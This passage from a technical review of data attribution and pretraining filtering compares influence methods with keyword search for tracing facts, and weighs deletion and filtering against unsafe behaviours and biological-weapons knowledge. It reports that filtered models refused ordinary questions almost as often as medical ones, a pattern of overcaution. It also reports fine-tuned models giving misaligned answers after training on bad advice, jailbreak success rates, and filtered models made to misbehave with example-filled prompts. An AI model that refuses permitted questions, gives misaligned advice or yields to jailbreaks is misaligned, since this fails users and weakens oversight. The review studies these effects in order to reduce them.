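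TRAK's recall@N on the functions fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as N rose from 1 to 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Every other gradient method stayed below 0.35. The distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero at every N and also lowered EK-FAC's. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well in all of these settings, but comparing the model's internal representations did not. The number of facts mattered less than the number of documents per fact.

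The scoring did not cause the decline. With 50 facts and no distractors, the top N documents are always 2% of the training set, so a random ranking would find 2% of the supporting documents for any N.

Part of the decline may even be correct behaviour for an influence method, since each of fifty redundant documents has little influence on its own. The supporting documents should still rank above irrelevant ones with no influence, but errors in other documents' scores can easily exceed such small scores. BM25 does not have this problem and can still find each copy. The name of a function has a weight of 3.5 in the formula above if it appears in 1 of 50 documents, and 3.9 if it appears in 50 of 2,500. So redundancy makes removal tests hard to pass and also makes influence methods worse at finding the supporting documents.

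BM25's success on CATT depends on each function having a unique name that appears in all its documents. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for tests in which shared words are not a reliable shortcut. Their version of TrackStar left out the mixing with query gradients and the optimiser's correction, so its poor results here are weaker evidence about the full method.

### Why confidently learned tokens vanish from the score

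Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. A language model's usual loss on a token is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The gradients of the two losses are:

∇(−log p) = −∇p / p

∇(−log(p/(1 − p))) = −∇p / p − ∇p / (1 − p) = −∇p / ( p(1 − p) )

Dividing the first by the second leaves 1 − p, so:

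cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) · log-odds gradient

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. It therefore shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Suppose a model has learned from many documents that f7 returns v7. In one of these documents, it gives v7 a probability of 0.99 and a randomly chosen number a probability of 0.05, so the scaling factors are 0.01 and 0.95. If the log-odds gradients of the two tokens are of similar size, the random number contributes 95 times as much to the document's gradient as v7 does. More copies of a fact push p closer to 1, which helps explain why redundancy harms attribution so much.

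Yu and colleagues therefore calculated the gradients with the log-odds loss, which removes the factor. They also scored each token of a document separately and averaged only the ten highest scores, so that a hundred uninformative tokens could not drown out a few informative ones. For the simplest gradient method, which just multiplies the two gradients, they give an example with 50 documents per fact and distractors:

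| Tokens included in the document's score | Recall@N with cross-entropy | Recall@N with log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top ten | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Across six gradient methods and all settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The paper's examples suggest why. In a document about one of the sorting rules, the highest-scoring tokens under cross-entropy were names of objects, which don't determine the answer. Under the log-odds loss, the highest-scoring tokens were the names of the queues, and the document rose from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12.

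The choice of ten tokens is harder to justify outside a benchmark. The best number was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions, and on a real corpus there are no known right answers to guide the choice. On FTRACE-TREx, the log-odds loss also made removal tests more effective for all three methods Yu and colleagues tried, but keeping only the top tokens made little difference.

Switching the loss to log-odds also changes what the score means. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, so more training on a token the model already predicts with near certainty would change the model very little. The log-odds score does not account for this, so it is better seen as a way to find documents that contain the relevant knowledge than as a more accurate estimate of influence at the end of training.

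Removing the 1 − p factor helped in CATT, but an earlier result from Chang and colleagues points in the opposite direction. Their implementation of TRAK used log-odds gradients and multiplied each sentence's score by a single average of 1 − p, which they found had little effect on the ranking. This version had an MRR of 0.001 on the 19.6 million T-REx sentences. When they applied the factor to each token separately, which turns the log-odds gradient back into the cross-entropy gradient, the MRR rose to 0.122.

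The two experiments differ in many ways, so the cause is uncertain. One possibility is that ordinary sentences are full of words that any language model predicts confidently, such as the "of" in "the city of". The log-odds loss gives these words as much weight as a confidently learned fact. This noise may not matter much among a few thousand documents about invented functions, but an irrelevant sentence is much more likely to score highly in a search through millions. Neither TRAK run scaled the gradients to length 1. That scaling helped a great deal in Chang and colleagues' other experiments, so the log-odds loss might still work on a large corpus if researchers combined the two.

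## What retraining shows about single facts and behaviours

BM25 is better than influence methods at finding the documents that state a fact. But deleting the documents that influence methods rank highest and retraining often lowers the model's accuracy on the fact more than deleting BM25's top-ranked documents does. Even after researchers delete every document known to state the fact, the retrained model can keep most of its accuracy on it.

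### Deleting the supporting sentences in FTRACE

Park and colleagues ran into this when they tested TRAK on FTRACE-TREx, the benchmark built from labelled Wikipedia sentences. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on its 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples. They picked 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and built three reduced training sets:

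- One left out the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact. The lists overlapped, so this came to 17,914 examples.
- Another left out BM25's top 500 for each fact, 18,146 examples in all.
- The last left out every example labelled as stating one of the 50 facts, 10,780 in all.

They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model again on each set and averaged the results over eight models. Deleting the examples on TRAK's list lowered accuracy on the 50 facts by 34 percentage points, compared with 12 for the labelled examples and 10 for BM25's list. Deleting the labelled examples should have lowered accuracy the most, because no labelled evidence for the facts remained.

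Park and colleagues conclude that finding a text that supports an answer is a different task from finding the text that caused a model to give it. But they chose only facts that the fine-tuned model answered correctly, so they measured these drops from 100%. A second model trained on the same data would miss some of those facts by chance, as happened with OLMo 2 when Nadkarni and colleagues restarted its training on unchanged data.

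Yu and colleagues measured the size of this effect when they repeated the test. They also chose 50 facts and, to avoid lucky answers, kept only those that the model already knew halfway through fine-tuning. Even so, eight models fine-tuned on the complete data with new seeds answered only 80% to 92% of the questions correctly, averaging 86%. If the same was true of Park and colleagues' models, the drops of 10 and 12 points are no larger than a change of seed would cause, and TRAK's drop shrinks from 34 points to about 20.

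Yu and colleagues also removed the same number of documents for every method. They cycled through the 50 facts, deleting the next document on each fact's list, until they had removed 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 documents. The largest total is the number of documents labelled as stating the 50 facts, and is 0.7% of the training set. For the influence methods, they retrained with eight seeds and compared each model with one trained on the complete data from the same seed. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points. "Corrected" means that the method used the log-odds loss and, except for TRAK, only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document.

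| Examples deleted | Drop at 2,000 | Drop at 5,000 | Drop at 11,522 | Share of labelled examples among the 11,522 | Drop on other facts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, corrected | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, original | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, corrected | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Gradient dot product, original | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
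| Gradient dot product, corrected | 11 | 16 | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Labelled examples | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

Deleting all of the labelled examples left accuracy at about 77%. Deleting BM25's list, which contained three-quarters of those examples, left accuracy at about 71%. Deleting the corrected TRAK list left it at 46%, even though that list contained only a quarter of the labelled examples.

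The last two rows are noisier than the others because Yu and colleagues retrained only one to three models for each of those results. BM25's 15 points have a standard error of 5 and the labelled examples' 9 points have one of 3, so the two are hard to tell apart. The gap between BM25 and corrected TRAK or EK-FAC is much too large to be seed noise. However, all of the results rest on the same 50 facts and on scores from a single fine-tuned model.

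In this test the original TRAK lowered accuracy more than BM25 at the two smaller budgets but less at the largest. Park and colleagues, whose number of deletions was closest to the largest budget, had found a large advantage for TRAK. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues calculated the TRAK scores from one model, whereas Park and colleagues averaged over ten. Changing the loss restored TRAK's advantage, so the result depends heavily on details of the method.

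The last column suggests that the influence methods found some documents that teach the model how to answer a type of question, as Yu and colleagues infer. Each of the 50 facts belongs to a relation, such as a person's place of birth, and 5,797 other newly learned facts share a relation with one of them. Deleting the corrected lists lowered accuracy on those other facts by 8 to 14 points. Accuracy on the 50 chosen facts fell about three times as much, so the deletions did not only cause general damage. Accuracy on facts with unrelated relations changed by at most 4 points for any list, which partly makes up for the lack of a random-removal control.

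These results also show that a floor for a fact is hard to define. If the labels are complete, a model that never trained on a sentence stating any of the 50 facts scores 77%, which should be the floor. Corrected TRAK would then have removed more than 400% (40/9) of the available accuracy. A deletion can go below such a floor only by also removing whatever lets the model answer without having read the fact in fine-tuning.

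### Deleting ten examples at a time

Jiao and colleagues ran smaller removal tests on both their fact-tracing tasks. Their version of FTRACE has 285 facts and 6,708 training examples. They deleted each method's top ten examples, fine-tuned the model again, and measured how often it still gave the right answer. LESS, the influence method in this test, compares the directions of two gradients after correcting them with the optimiser's statistics.

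| Model | BM25's top 10 deleted | Internal representations' top 10 deleted | LESS's top 10 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 49.3% | 57.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 35.7% | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 39.3% | 40.0% | 29.3% |

Deleting the examples LESS selected did the most damage on all three models, although LESS was very bad at finding supporting examples. On the largest model its mean reciprocal rank was 0.010, compared to 0.850 for BM25. A fact with a supporting example in the top ten has a reciprocal rank of at least 0.1, so LESS can have ranked one that high for at most a tenth of the facts. Nearly all the examples it selected must have lacked the fact.

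This could mean that LESS found the examples that taught the model to answer, but the experiment can't distinguish that from general damage to the model. Jiao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of models retrained on the complete data or after a random deletion. If they deleted ten examples for every fact, the total could reach 2,850, more than 40% of the training set. The totals may also have differed between methods, because a method that selects the same examples for several facts deletes fewer overall.

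In their second test, which used the swapped names, such as "Canada" in place of "Italy", they deleted the top ten examples for each swap and measured how often the retrained model still gave the swapped answer.

| Method | Pythia, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Internal representations | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradients, dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
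| Gradients, direction only | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |

This test has a much better floor, since Jiao and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model gave the swapped answer to only 1.9% of held-out questions when they left the fact examples out of fine-tuning, compared to 43.6% with them. Comparing gradient directions therefore found a set of examples whose removal eliminated nearly the whole effect.

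It did so by deleting ten of the roughly 60 examples for each swap, which is surprising given how redundant they were. The swap was probably easier to undo because half of the training examples for each name still gave the right answer, and the pretrained model had already learned most of these facts. Removing a few of the strongest false examples could be enough to restore the right answer.

The starting point is again a problem, because the test used only questions to which the model had given the swapped answer in all five rounds of generation. The rate before retraining was therefore 100% by construction, and some of the fall would have happened without deleting anything. The test also used few questions. The training set implies about 275 held-out questions, and based on the share with swapped answers, at most about 25 could be used for Pythia, 37 for the smaller Llama and 120 for the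 larger one. For Pythia, the best and worst methods differ by one or two questions. For the larger Llama, BM25 and gradient direction differ by about 30 questions, too many to explain by the choice of questions alone. But LESS, a close relative of the winning method, left 23% of the swapped answers in place, so the success may not carry over to a slightly different implementation.

### Pretraining without the documents about a question

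All of these tests repeat only the fine-tuning. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, repeated pretraining as well. They had found that language models answer trivia questions correctly much more often when many training documents mention both the subject of the question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to more than 55% as the number of such documents grew from 10 to 10,000. People, by contrast, did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions were probably not inherently harder.

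To test whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large web corpus. They then grouped questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, by the number of documents that mention both names: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on. They drew 100 questions from each group, deleted every document that matched any of them, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model from scratch.

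On questions with few matching documents, the two models did about equally badly. On questions with many, the second model was clearly worse, and Kandpal and colleagues take this as evidence that the link is causal. It probably is, but the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from losing those documents, because the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. They dealt with this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the overall decline affects those questions too. Questions with few matching documents don't work as a control, since a model that already fails them has little accuracy to lose. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30% of C4, would have separated the two effects.

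The matching was also loose. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something relevant, and 40% only mentioned both names. The retraining result therefore applies to documents that mention both names, whether or not they answer the question.

### Unsafe answers and bad advice

No single sentence states a behaviour, so researchers usually mix examples of it into fine-tuning data and then try to remove them. Jiao and colleagues added 66 to 97 unsafe examples, from one of three datasets, to 10,000 ordinary conversations. They deleted the 30 examples that a method ranked as most responsible for unsafe behaviour, fine-tuned again, and had GPT-4o judge the model's answers. They compared LESS with WildGuard, a language model that was trained to recognise harmful text and doesn't use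 the fine-tuned model. The table gives the percentage of answers that got the worst safety score.

| Model | Unsafe dataset | Nothing deleted | LESS's 30 deleted | WildGuard's 30 deleted | No unsafe examples at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | ToxicChat | 9.3 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | XSTest-response | 74.0 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 62.0 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | JailbreakBench | 38.7 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 33.3 |
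| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | ToxicChat | 17.3 | 10.0 | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | XSTest-response | 68.0 | 54.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | JailbreakBench | 52.7 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | ToxicChat | 40.7 | 22.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | XSTest-response | 86.0 | 72.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 56.0 |

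The gain from deleting LESS's examples varied by dataset. On XSTest-response it was 14 to 16 points for every model. On ToxicChat it ranged from 4 to 18 points, and on JailbreakBench it was about 5 points for the two Llama models and negative for Pythia. There was little to gain on JailbreakBench because adding its unsafe examples had raised the rate by only 4 to 5 points.

Individual results are unreliable. On ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter model was safer after deleting the examples LESS selected than after training with no unsafe examples, although at least 67 unsafe examples remained in the data. In the same experiment, comparing internal representations identified the JailbreakBench examples almost perfectly, but deleting the 30 it selected raised the large model's unsafe rate from 60% to 74%. The results are averaged over five rounds of generation, which doesn't reduce the variation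 between training runs. The XSTest-response rates are all multiples of 2%, as they would be if each round used only the dataset's ten reference prompts.

The comparison between LESS and WildGuard is more convincing, because LESS did better in all nine rows. That would happen about once in 500 times if the two were equally good and the rows independent. WildGuard was the better detector on average, so the pattern resembles the one for facts, where the method that is better at identifying the documents is worse at removing the ability. But LESS may have had an unfair advantage if the prompts used to rank the examples were also the test prompts. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) also reports that deleting the top 100 examples on an attribution method's list lowered the unsafe rate more than deleting the top 100 on its competitors'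 lists.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion on real fine-tuning data, where nobody had planted the harmful examples. The data was Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 examples for turning language models into assistants. The researchers deleted the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then trained three small models on the rest, with three seeds each. The success rate of attempts to get around the models' safety training fell by 7 to 11 percentage points, a larger drop than after random deletion. Deleting the 20% that a language model judged least safe changed the rate by 2 points or less. But at least 30% of the attempts still succeeded on every model. Without a floor, meaning the success rate if none of the fine-tuning data contributed, we can't know how much of that came from the remaining 80% of the data.

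Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. This raised its rate of misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions from under 5% to about 45%. They then ranked the examples with EK-FAC, deleted a fifth of them, and retrained with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order.

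Deleting a random fifth barely changed the rate. Deleting the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, so the ranking contained information about which examples mattered. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise found that, within the same type of bad data, some examples produce a more misaligned model than others. But deleting the most influential fifth closed only about an eighth of the gap between 45% and the floor.

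The reason in this case is redundancy, which Paulo and colleagues showed by training on small parts of the data. A random 5%, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set. Even the least harmful selections of 5% produced a misalignment rate of about 20%. Deleting 95% of the examples would therefore still leave a clearly misaligned model, so a test that removed only 20% could not have eliminated the behaviour even with a perfect ranking of the examples.

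### Why finding the documents need not remove the fact

A retrained model can still give the same answer after researchers have deleted the documents that a good search returned. There are at least three possible reasons: the search missed some copies, the model learned the answer in pretraining, or other documents make the answer a good guess without stating it.

Missed copies are the obvious possible explanation, as in the Varnholt example, and labelling errors could hide more of them. Two documents can also support a fact together when neither does so alone. Park and colleagues give the example of a model trained on one sentence saying that the largest pyramid is in Giza and another, elsewhere, saying that Giza is in Egypt. The model could then name the country the pyramid is in, although the benchmark would count neither sentence as supporting that fact.

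For FTRACE, however, missed copies are probably not the main explanation. Most unlabelled copies should share words with the questions, and roughly a quarter of the examples on BM25's list did so without being labelled as supporting. Deleting the whole list lowered accuracy by 15 points, not reliably more than the 9 points from deleting the labelled examples alone. Deleting corrected TRAK's list, which had far fewer labelled examples, lowered accuracy by 40 points.

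Knowledge from pretraining explains more. The pretrained model got these facts wrong, but it may have ranked the right answer second or failed to follow the fill-in-the-blank format. In either case, fine-tuning only has to teach the model to give an answer it already learned, and thousands of sentences about other facts can do that.

Removing fine-tuning data can undo only what fine-tuning added, which may be very little for ordinary facts. In Jiao and colleagues' swapped-names experiment, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave the true answer to 85.5% of held-out questions without any fine-tuning on the facts. The two smaller models scored 24.2% and 51.2%, and training on the facts, half of them swapped, raised their scores by only 5 to 6 points. A removal test on true facts in that setting could have taken away only those few points, however good the ranking of training examples was.

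Documents can also raise the probability of an answer without stating the fact. Park and colleagues suggest that a model could work out that someone from Korea is Korean after reading that someone from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. Keyword search ranks such documents low when they don't contain the names in the question, while an influence method can rank them high. This may be why deleting the documents chosen by influence methods did more damage in FTRACE than deleting those chosen by keyword search. So a large drop after deletion is evidence that the documents mattered for the answer, but not that the model learned the fact from them.

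The experiments differ in which of these explanations they can exclude:

| Experiment | Missed copies | Knowledge from pretraining | Documents that only make the answer likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE, all labelled examples deleted | Only if the labels are complete | Not excluded | Not excluded, though the drop on facts with the same relation is a sign of them |
| FTRACE, top ten deleted | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
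| Swapped names, top ten deleted | Not excluded, because about 50 examples of each swap remain | Excluded, because models without the examples almost never give the swapped answer | Not excluded, because the swap is itself a pattern across many examples |
| C4, all documents with both names deleted | Not excluded, because the search can miss a name | Excluded, because the model trained from scratch | Not excluded, because documents with only one of the names remain |

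For behaviours, a model that never saw the harmful examples serves as the baseline for the retrained model, as a floor does for facts. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the rate of misaligned answers was below 5% before they added the bad advice, which rules out earlier training as the main source. In Jiao and colleagues' toxicity test, fine-tuning on ordinary conversations alone gave unsafe rates of up to 62%, so earlier training can't be ruled out as the main source there.

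Deletion tests on Yu and colleagues' invented functions would rule out nearly all of these explanations, because only the fine-tuning documents give each function's value and other functions offer no useful hint. BM25 found every supporting document when there were no distractors, so if accuracy survived the deletion of those documents, the retraining or the test would have to be at fault. However, Yu and colleagues report removal tests only for FTRACE, so nobody has yet used the functions as a positive control for deletion.

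## Pretraining from scratch without hazardous text

In filtered pretraining, researchers delete documents by topic, for example with a filter that recognises text about dangerous biology. They do not use attribution scores, so they can filter the documents before training a model.

The experiment therefore tests a whole class of text instead of a ranked list. In the Varnholt example, the equivalent would be deleting every document that mentions chemists or Halvenmoor. That would remove all five supporting documents, including the town-history page that misspells her name, and the probability of the right answer would fall to its floor of 0.02. It would also remove thousands of documents that have nothing to do with Varnholt's birthplace.

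### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data with and without text related to biological weapons. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts. Its questions cover harmless facts about subjects such as virology and laboratory techniques, which serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The makers of the test also published 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used both sets to build their filter in four steps:

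1. A language model read 15,231 of the papers on the proxy subjects and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
2. The same model checked each term again on its own, and the researchers kept only terms for which the proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of the occurrences. This left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
3. The filter flagged every training document that contained two or more of the terms.
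4. In some versions, a small text classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents then read each flagged document. Documents that it scored below a threshold went back into the training data.

The third step is a keyword search that is cruder than BM25 because it gives every term the same weight and does not rank the documents. Building and running the filter, including the classifier, took less than 1% of the computation used to train one model.

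Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from a web corpus of 410 million documents, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and more examples of following instructions. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the web documents, or about 34.5 million. The two main filtered models both trained without these documents and differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, where the "strong" filter deleted everything the blocklist flagged (9.36% of documents) and the "weak" filter deleted only what the classifier confirmed (4.96%). To keep the share of scientific text similar, the researchers replaced the documents deleted from the weakly filtered mixture with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

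The filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass through their data, so that they saw as many tokens as the unfiltered model. This avoids the problem in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, where deleting 30% of the corpus also shortened training by 30%.

### Scores on proxy questions and general tests

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 of its 1,273 questions, because three other language models had all answered them correctly from the options alone, and used the remaining 868. In a second version with 1,076 questions, the model never sees the options together. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

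The table gives their closed-book results, meaning that the model had to answer from what it learned in training. All figures are percentages.

| | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy questions, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Proxy questions, options never shown together | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
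| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

The strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version and slightly more than 100% on the other version. The weak filter removed 50% and 84%, respectively. The two versions probably differ so much because a model that sees all four options can rule some out with general knowledge of biology. If so, a model without the hazardous knowledge would still score above 25% on multiple choice, and the filters removed a larger share of the ability than the multiple-choice figures suggest.

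O'Brien and colleagues considered another explanation, that the filtered model had seen fewer multiple-choice questions and was worse at the format. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on 98,764 documents of multiple-choice questions, with biology research removed. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

On the 405 excluded questions, the unfiltered model scored 73%, the weakly filtered model 57% and the strongly filtered model 49%. Tricks such as picking the longest answer do not depend on biology, so filtering out biology should not have lowered the scores this much. Other models probably got many of these questions right by recognising which option was a true statement, so excluding the questions discards some evidence about knowledge along with the tricks.

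There was no random-removal control, but the four general tests partly make up for its absence. A model that had become worse at everything would have lost points on them too, and the strongly filtered model lost at most two on any of them. With the weak filter, the average of the four tests rose from 56.1% to 57.9%, but almost all of the increase comes from LAMBADA. That seven-point jump may be partly seed noise, because each column describes a single trained model.

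Noise is much less likely to explain the drop on the proxy questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained two more filtered models, also applying the classifier to their web data. All four filtered models scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the multiple-choice version and between 24.4% and 26.8% on the other. With 868 questions, the sampling error of one score is about 1.6 points, so the differences among the four mean little, but all four scored well below the unfiltered model.

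Two features of the design favour the filter. The blocklist came from the same collection of papers that the test's makers used to write the questions, so its terms fit the test unusually well. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge in general has no such guide. The unfiltered model was also weak for its size, scoring 53% on the full test compared to 67% for the similarly sized OLMo 2, because the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% and spent the rest of their budget on filtering. A stronger model's score could have fallen further, and the model might also have learned more from whatever the filter missed.

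### How much of the text the filter caught

O'Brien and colleagues report that the blocklist flagged 98% of the proxy documents in a labelled test set, and conclude that it probably removed the vast majority of such documents from the training data. The test set does not support this conclusion well. Some of its documents were scientific papers or a language model's rewrites of them as lectures, articles and exams, and these tend to be full of technical terms. The rest were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The 98% figure therefore does not measure how often the blocklist misses a web page, such as one that explains an idea in plain words.

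The blocklist's precision is low, and it included terms as general as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses". On the same test set, 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. The share was probably much lower on the web corpus as a whole. The researchers also trained a model with a narrower filter, which removed a flagged document only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least one-half. That filter removed 0.94% of the web documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed. This implies that, by the classifier's estimate, roughly eight in nine of the 34.5 million documents the blocklist deleted were more likely than not to be harmless.

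O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much text rather than too little. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, writes in a companion post, *Deep Ignorance*, that it was surprised by how little harm this did. It concluded that missing hazardous text is a more common concern than deleting harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues add that deleting so much may change a model in ways that standard tests do not measure.

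### Filtering weapons text at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a similar experiment at Anthropic. They trained a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the text it identified, and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and useful abilities did not decline.

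The 33% is the share of the model's accuracy above guessing that the filter removed. On a four-option test, for example, an unfiltered model that scored 34% would be nine points above guessing, and losing a third of that would bring it down to 31%. On the multiple-choice proxy questions, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between 42% and 50%. The two experiments used different filters, models and tests, so the gap is not evidence that one filter was better.

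### Filtering single tokens

Both of these filters delete whole documents, but a model can learn about a subject from a few words in a document about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, which picked up basic French from English web pages with an occasional French phrase. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole page, so Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead. Because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, the researchers tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

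To do this, they needed a label for every token. They started from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. The labelling took four steps:

1. A language model described what each feature of a published autoencoder for Gemma 2, an open model, responds to. A second one decided which descriptions were medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones.
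2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly, at least four standard deviations above the average.
3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This is meant to label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.
4. Running Gemma 2 on the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier. It combines a model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, since the words on both sides of "virus" show whether it refers to a disease or a computer program.

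On web documents, the finished classifier had an F1 score of 0.89, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using its labels in pretraining. The first lets the model read the medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. The second also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web pages selected for educational value. About 23% of these pages contained no medical tokens. A separate document classifier marked 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so deleting the pages would have removed as much other text as medical text. The researchers compared token and document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When the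 two methods raised the loss on medical papers equally, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less.

To compare models of different sizes, the researchers calculated how much computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the largest filtered models, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth as much computation to match document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth as much to match token removal. With both methods, the gap grew with model size.

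The factor of 7,000 is less certain than it looks because it probably relies on extending the trend beyond the measured models. In this kind of training, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, because larger models also train on more text. One seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model in the comparison had 61 million. The factor of 30 corresponds to about 330 million parameters, well within the measured range.

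Comparing models by loss also favors token filtering, because that method directly stops the model from learning to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore trained the largest models to answer questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores on other subjects barely changed, apart from a small drop in biology with token filtering. In free-form answers to common health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, and document filtering had a weaker effect. Some answers were fluent but false, such as one that listed cancer as a cause of dry lips.

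Filtering could make a model harder to control if it no longer recognises the subject it should avoid. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the filtered models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal declined new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

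They also varied when filtering began. Leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective by the computation measure. Removal tests that restart from a checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues' did, may therefore greatly understate the effect of removing the same documents from the start.

### Knowledge and behaviours

Filtering seems to work less well for behaviours than for knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a safety classifier to filter harmful web text as part of a larger pretraining recipe. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from that paper, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and it was easier to make misbehave with a prompt full of examples.

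O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how models learn scientific facts and behaviours from training data. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove most of its sources. Being rude, or going along with a harmful request, takes no special knowledge, and a model could pick it up from almost any text. Rosser and Lee give a similar explanation for why deleting fine-tuning examples did not remove most of the behaviours they studied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and notes that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data produce abilities.

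The evidence for this distinction is thin. The models trained on text filtered for toxicity were about a quarter the size of those trained without biology, and the researchers used different filters and tests.

### What developers disclose

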